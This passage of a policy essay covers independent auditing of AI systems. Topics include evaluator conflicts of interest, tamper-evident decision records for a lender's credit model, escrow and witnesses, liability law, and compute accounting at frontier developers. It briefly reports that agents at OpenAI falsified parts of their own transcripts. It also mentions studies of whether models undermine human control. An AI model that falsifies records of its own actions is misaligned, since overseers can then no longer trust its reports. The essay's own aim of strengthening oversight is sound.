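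The same month, OpenAI invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the programme's protocols. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. An operator that can set the length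 and scope of a pilot can also decide whether to run another.

People's careers create a similar dependence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One of the people who assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist entry for simultaneous employment still read "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about several past years. PNAS, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

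AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar that company's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the assessment. A competitor's money would, if anything, give an evaluator a reason to be too harsh. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces ties between the forum's members, AI companies and a small circle of donors.

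Bak-Coleman documents relationships but no false reports. Most people who understand how frontier models are trained have worked at a company that trains them, so a strict cooling-off period would rule out many of the best evaluators while the field is still small. A sensible compromise would require evaluators to disclose jobs and consulting from the past few years, and exclude anyone negotiating for a job with the company they are evaluating. The second rule would be a small burden, since evaluators can finish the evaluation before they start negotiating.

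Free use of a company's models creates a technical problem as well as a financial one. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose each misses a given fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

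0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.5%

An evaluator who searches an operator's transcripts with the operator's own model faces this risk even if she is impartial. Running some of the searches with a competitor's model would reduce the risk, if the operator allows its transcripts to leave its infrastructure.

### How far checkable records limit leniency

*Who Audits Whom* treats control over the auditor and the integrity of the evidence as separate problems. Altered records can fool even an auditor whom the regulator appoints and pays, and perfect records don't stop an auditor from writing a lenient report. But better records make some kinds of leniency riskier, because they help a second auditor expose it.

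Suppose the regulator repeats one audit in five. If the lender can alter its records after the first auditor leaves, the second auditor might find only a quarter of the false statements in the report. The chance of exposure is then 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, and it still takes a $40 million penalty to deter false statements. If the lender had committed to its records every night and the second auditor could find 90% of the false statements, the chance would rise to 18% and the penalty needed would fall to about $11 million, with the same number of inspections.

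In one respect, committed records are better evidence than Gujarat's repeat readings. Pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor whose figure differed from the college's could blame the ten days between visits. A record of decision 4071 that matches the root from March 3 is the same for both auditors. The first auditor should also sign a list of the hashes of every record she examined and deposit it with the regulator. She couldn't later claim that the lender had never shown her the refusal at 612. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could prevent her from making this list by banning notes.

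An auditor can be lenient more easily in choosing what to examine. If she wants to please the lender, she can test ten decisions instead of a thousand, or put off examining the credit model's latest version until next year, and her report would still contain no false statements. The signed list of hashes would at least show that she had looked at only ten decisions, and a regulator could set a minimum sample size and draw the sample at random.

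An auditor has the most room to favour the operator when the audit calls for judgement. Two auditors can agree that the software fault led to 3,000 wrongful refusals and disagree about whether this was a "material deviation", the term the Illinois Act uses for what an auditor must report. Bond ratings show how payment can influence such judgements. S&P and Moody's rated the same bonds, but S&P's ratings rose where it had more to gain from its clients. Part of that rise may have reflected better information, but no hash could have shown how much. Assigning auditors at random would help because it removes the reward for a lenient judgement, even if nobody can prove that the judgement was lenient.

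An auditor could also deposit the hash of her draft report with the regulator before the operator sees the draft. If the regulator later obtained the draft, it could compare it with the final report and ask about each change in tone or emphasis. Operators could still correct factual errors, since the auditor could justify those changes. But an auditor who worries about her next contract may soften the first draft too.

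## A complete regime tested against five failures

A working regime combines checkable records with evaluators the regulator assigns, so that a lender that gets past one check still faces another. The design below is one way to do this for the lender that makes a million decisions a year.

### Who does what

The lender's software writes a record before any decision takes effect. The record contains the application number, the score, the outcome, any override by a loan officer, and hashes of the applicant's data, the model and its settings, such as the threshold of 600. An outside company runs a recorder between the credit model and the systems that send letters and pay out loans. A sealed module with its own clock and counter signs each record, and the company adds its own signature. The applicant's letter comes with a receipt that shows her score, the record's hash and both signatures.

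Every hour, the lender deposits the evidence for about 114 decisions. One escrow agent gets the Merkle root, the number and hash of every record, and the hashes of the models and settings in use. Listing every hash takes only 32 megabytes a year, and it lets the regulator look up a receipt without asking the lender for a proof. A second escrow agent stores the encrypted records. Three organisations hold shares of the decryption keys, and any two can rebuild a key. Five witnesses compare each new root with the last one, and the regulator accepts a root only if four of them have signed it.

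The regulator assigns an evaluator at random from an accredited list and has someone else repeat one audit in five. A levy on all lenders pays the evaluators, agents, key holders, witnesses and the recorder's company at fixed rates, so none of them depends on one lender's goodwill.

| Role | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Make decisions and create records | Backdate a signature, replace a deposit or block its release |
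| Recorder's company | Capture and sign every decision that passes through the recorder | Forge the lender's signature |
| Agent with the hashes | Date deposits and report late ones | Read a record |
| Agent with the encrypted records | Release them when a listed trigger occurs | Decrypt them |
| Key holders | Rebuild a key, if two of the three agree that a trigger has occurred | Get the encrypted records on their own |
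| Witnesses | Refuse to sign a root that rewrites the past | See any record, or tell whether it is true |
| Evaluator | Read records, test the model and interview staff | Choose its clients or set its fee |
| Regulator | Assign evaluators, demand records, and enter the premises after a failed check | Forge or alter a record |
| Applicant | Check her receipt and complain | See other people's records |

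Without asking the lender, the regulator can see whether each deposit arrived on time with enough signatures, whether the numbering is unbroken, and which model and settings the lender declared. It can match receipts to the list of hashes and compare the number of decisions with the credit bureau's bills. It can read a record only after a trigger such as a complaint.

### Five ways to cheat

| Failure | What exposes it | How soon | What stays hidden |
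|---|---|---|---|
| Staff edit a record after a complaint | The applicant's receipt or the deposited record | When the lender quotes the false score | A score that was false from the start |
| The lender keeps decisions out of the recorder | The credit bureau's list and calls to applicants | About a month | People turned away before a credit check |
| The lender and an escrow agent collude | Witnesses and test withdrawals | Within an hour for a replaced root, later for a destroyed file | Warnings about an investigation |
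| An evaluator is lenient | Repeat audits | One to several years | Leniency that the repeat evaluator shares |
| The live model differs from the audited one | The hourly list and the attestation with each letter | Within an hour | Changes outside the files that the lender hashes |

Changing 612 to 588 in the lender's database would now achieve little. The applicant has a receipt for 612, and if she loses it, her complaint lets the regulator obtain the deposited record. A replacement record would carry a later date and a new number. The regime could also catch the original fault before anyone complained. If the lender had to give a nightly zero-knowledge proof that every refusal had either a score below 600 or a recorded override, it could not have produced one for March 3. A score that was false from the start would still go undetected until an evaluator recalculated it from the applicant's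 data.

To find decisions that bypassed the recorder, the regulator compares the bureau's list of credit reports with the lender's log each month. The lender may say that the unmatched applicants withdrew, so the regulator calls some of them at random. Suppose 10,000 credit reports have no matching decision and the lender actually refused 1,000 of those people. Thirty calls have a 96% chance of reaching at least one of them, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. If the regulator instead checked random receipts from all million applicants, it would need about 3,000 checks for a similar chance. Neither method finds people whom the lender's website turns away before ordering a credit report. To find those refusals, the regulator must submit test applications, much as German tax inspectors buy a coffee to check that the till records the sale.

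An escrow agent can help the lender replace a root only if at least three witnesses sign both the old version and the new one. It can more easily destroy an encrypted file. Monthly test withdrawals would expose large losses but probably not the loss of a single file, so the regime needs a backup copy with another agent. Signatures and hashes can't stop an agent from telling the lender which records the regulator has requested. The regulator can hide its interest by requesting decoy records too, but then it opens the files of people who have nothing to do with the case.

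A lenient evaluator is likely to be caught sooner if it audits more lenders. If one audit in five is repeated and records are well preserved, each false report has about an 18% chance of being exposed. An evaluator that falsifies one lender's report every year has a 55% chance of being caught within four years. One that falsifies reports for ten lenders has an 86% chance of being caught in the first year, if the repeats are independent of one another. The regulator should therefore assign several lenders to each evaluator.

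An unapproved model shows up in the hourly list or in the enclave's attestation, but a lender can also change its decisions without touching the model, by changing its filters, tools or instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". If the lender raised its threshold from 600 to 620, it would refuse more people and the model's hash would still match, so the regime hashes the settings too. It would not detect a change in how the credit bureau calculates its data.

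### What only a law can supply

The lender could agree to all this by contract, but a lender with something to hide would decline. A law has to require a record of every decision and specify its fields, because a general duty to keep logs would let the lender omit the score. The law also has to set a deposit deadline, with an automatic report to the regulator when a lender misses it.

If an escrow agent releases evidence, the lender could sue it for breach of contract, and an applicant could complain about the disclosure of her finances. The law should protect an agent that releases a record in good faith after a listed trigger, but not one that carelessly leaks records. It should also void any clause that requires the lender's consent to a release.

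The regulator needs a power of entry as a last resort. If the numbers don't match and the lender has no good explanation, inspectors should be able to arrive unannounced, copy the systems and look for a second decision process. A failed check gives them a specific reason to enter, which also protects lenders from speculative searches.

Finally, a failed check needs a consequence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. A court or regulator can go further and change what the company must prove.

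### The EU's presumption of defect

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products even if nobody was at fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

A claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect its trade secrets. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

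The court also presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The EU's recitals apply this to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. But the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so until then this presumption will depend mostly on other laws.

The applicant refused on March 3 could not use the Directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not pure economic loss or discrimination. Even if the refusal made her psychologically ill, she would have to show that the credit model was unsafe, which is different from showing that it was wrong. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that companies selling AI agents will likewise not owe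 compensation under the Directive for money an agent loses.

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new ones. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt national laws. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4.

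The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules.

A lending law could copy the Product Liability Directive's approach. If a lender could not produce a record that matched its deposited hash, the court would presume that the applicant's plausible account was correct, and the lender could rebut this with the credit bureau's data. This works only if the presumption leaves the lender no better off than the true record would. The Directive doesn't always meet that condition. If a manufacturer withholds evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but the claimant normally still has to prove that the defect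 caused the harm, unless the harm is typical of the defect. A manufacturer whose records would prove both the defect and the causation may therefore do better by withholding them.

### When the evidence no longer exists

A manufacturer that has destroyed a record may argue that the record is no longer at its disposal, and the Directive leaves penalties for breaking the disclosure duty to national law. The EU's rules on lawsuits over anticompetitive conduct deal with destruction directly, in a chapter titled *Disclosure of Evidence*. In US federal courts, the main rule on the destruction of electronic records is Rule 37(e). *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, explains it in detail.

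| Rule | Trigger | Is intent necessary? | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | No | Presume that the product was defective |
| EU competition damages rules | A party, third party or lawyer destroys relevant evidence | The clause does not mention it | Penalise them, including by presuming an issue proven against a party |
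| US Rule 37(e) | A party loses electronic information it should have taken reasonable steps to preserve, and nobody can restore or replace it | Only for the severest sanctions | Repair the harm to the other side or, if there was intent, presume the information was unfavourable or end the case |

Before the US rule took effect in December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed judges to tell a jury to assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if the party had only been negligent. For electronic records, judges can now give that instruction only if they find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. That intent is hard to prove, as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case found.

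Rule 37(e) also fits poorly with escrow. Electronic information is not legally "lost" if somebody else has a copy, so a lender that deliberately deleted decision 4071 would escape the rule's sanctions if an escrow agent still had the record. A court might punish the lender under its other powers, but a recording law needs its own penalty for trying to destroy records.

The US rule does not create a duty to keep records. That duty normally begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable, and neither was true when the lender refused the applicant in March. A separate legal duty to record would help, because a court could infer that a missing record was no accident if the lender knew about the duty and usually complied. Courts have also sanctioned a party whose data was deleted because it stopped paying the storage company.

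Without an early deposit, parties can spend years arguing about which records existed. In May 2025, the court hearing the newspapers' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs and postponed a decision on sanctions (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers filed a motion accusing the company of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The motion alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Hourly deposits would have given the court an independent count of the logged conversations, but would not have settled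 whether OpenAI could search them.

### A small lender

A credit union that makes 5,000 loan decisions a year with a rented model cannot run this regime alone. The software vendor can record and sign decisions for all its customers and deposit the records together. An evaluator can audit the vendor's model once, then check each credit union's settings and overrides. If an audit costs $300,000 and 200 credit unions split it equally, each would pay $1,500.

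Because the vendor has its own reason to hide a fault in the model and its customers have a reason to expose it, each credit union should keep its own copies of the receipts. Random sampling works less well at this scale. If 1% of the decisions are missing, the regulator needs about 290 receipts for a 95% chance of finding a gap. That is nearly as many as at the large lender, but it is 6% of the credit union's applicants. Matching the whole log to the bureau's list is easier.

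### A frontier developer

At a frontier AI developer, the most important records may concern models that no customer uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can find the main public product well controlled but miss a riskier internal tool with broader permissions. Internal tools have no applicants to keep receipts and no credit bureau to supply a second list, so omitted records are much harder to find.

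The developer's records have to be compared with its total use of computing power. The developer would record every training run, every internal release of a model and every change to what its AI agents may do, along with the computing time each job used. Independent meters would measure the total. If the meters showed 100 million chip-hours in a month and the recorded jobs accounted for 97 million, the developer would have to show whether the other 3 million were idle time or an undisclosed run. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing power.

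They do not expect audits at their two lower assurance levels to find undisclosed training runs. They think auditors could find major runs at AAL-3, if the accounting of computing power were good enough, and even relatively small ones at AAL-4. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

A frontier developer should deposit only the hashes of its internal records outside, because the records would attract spies even if encrypted. The records could stay on the developer's premises, in storage that the developer and the evaluator have to open together. The evaluator would then enter the premises routinely, not just as a last resort. The AI agents also must not have access to the recorder, since agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts.

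Agents can produce far more records than a lender. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* reports a rate of 27,000 records a second for signing without waiting for each record to be written to disk. At that rate, one computer could produce 2.3 billion records a day, or 1.2 terabytes at 512 bytes each. The developer should wait for the disk only before the most consequential actions, such as starting a training run or expanding an agent's permissions.

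### Whether it costs more than it saves

The large lender would need very little computing. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* reports that building and signing a Merkle tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, so a year of the lender's decisions would take about a second. The encrypted records would take up about 2 gigabytes. At the rates Bindschaedler and colleagues projected, publishing roots for a million records on a public blockchain would cost about $23.

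Paying people costs far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, or 30 to 60 cents per decision, and repeating one audit in five raises this to 36 to 72 cents. Their estimate is for frontier developers. There appears to be no published estimate for lenders, or for what witnesses and escrow agents for AI records would charge. The lender would also have to pay engineers to connect its systems.

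Nobody has measured the savings either. Suppose a fault wrongly refuses 3,000 people, and each pays $500 more for a loan elsewhere. Preventing the fault would save them $1.5 million, so audits costing $720,000 a year would pay for themselves if they prevented one such fault about every two years. A lender with a simple, stable model may not have faults that often.

The objection is therefore much stronger against yearly audits than against records and deposits. A legislature could require every large lender to make deposits and issue receipts, but audit only those that fail a check and a random tenth of the others each year. If few lenders failed a check, audits would cost an average of about 4 to 7 cents per decision. But a lender whose records match but whose model is unfair could go ten years or more without an audit.
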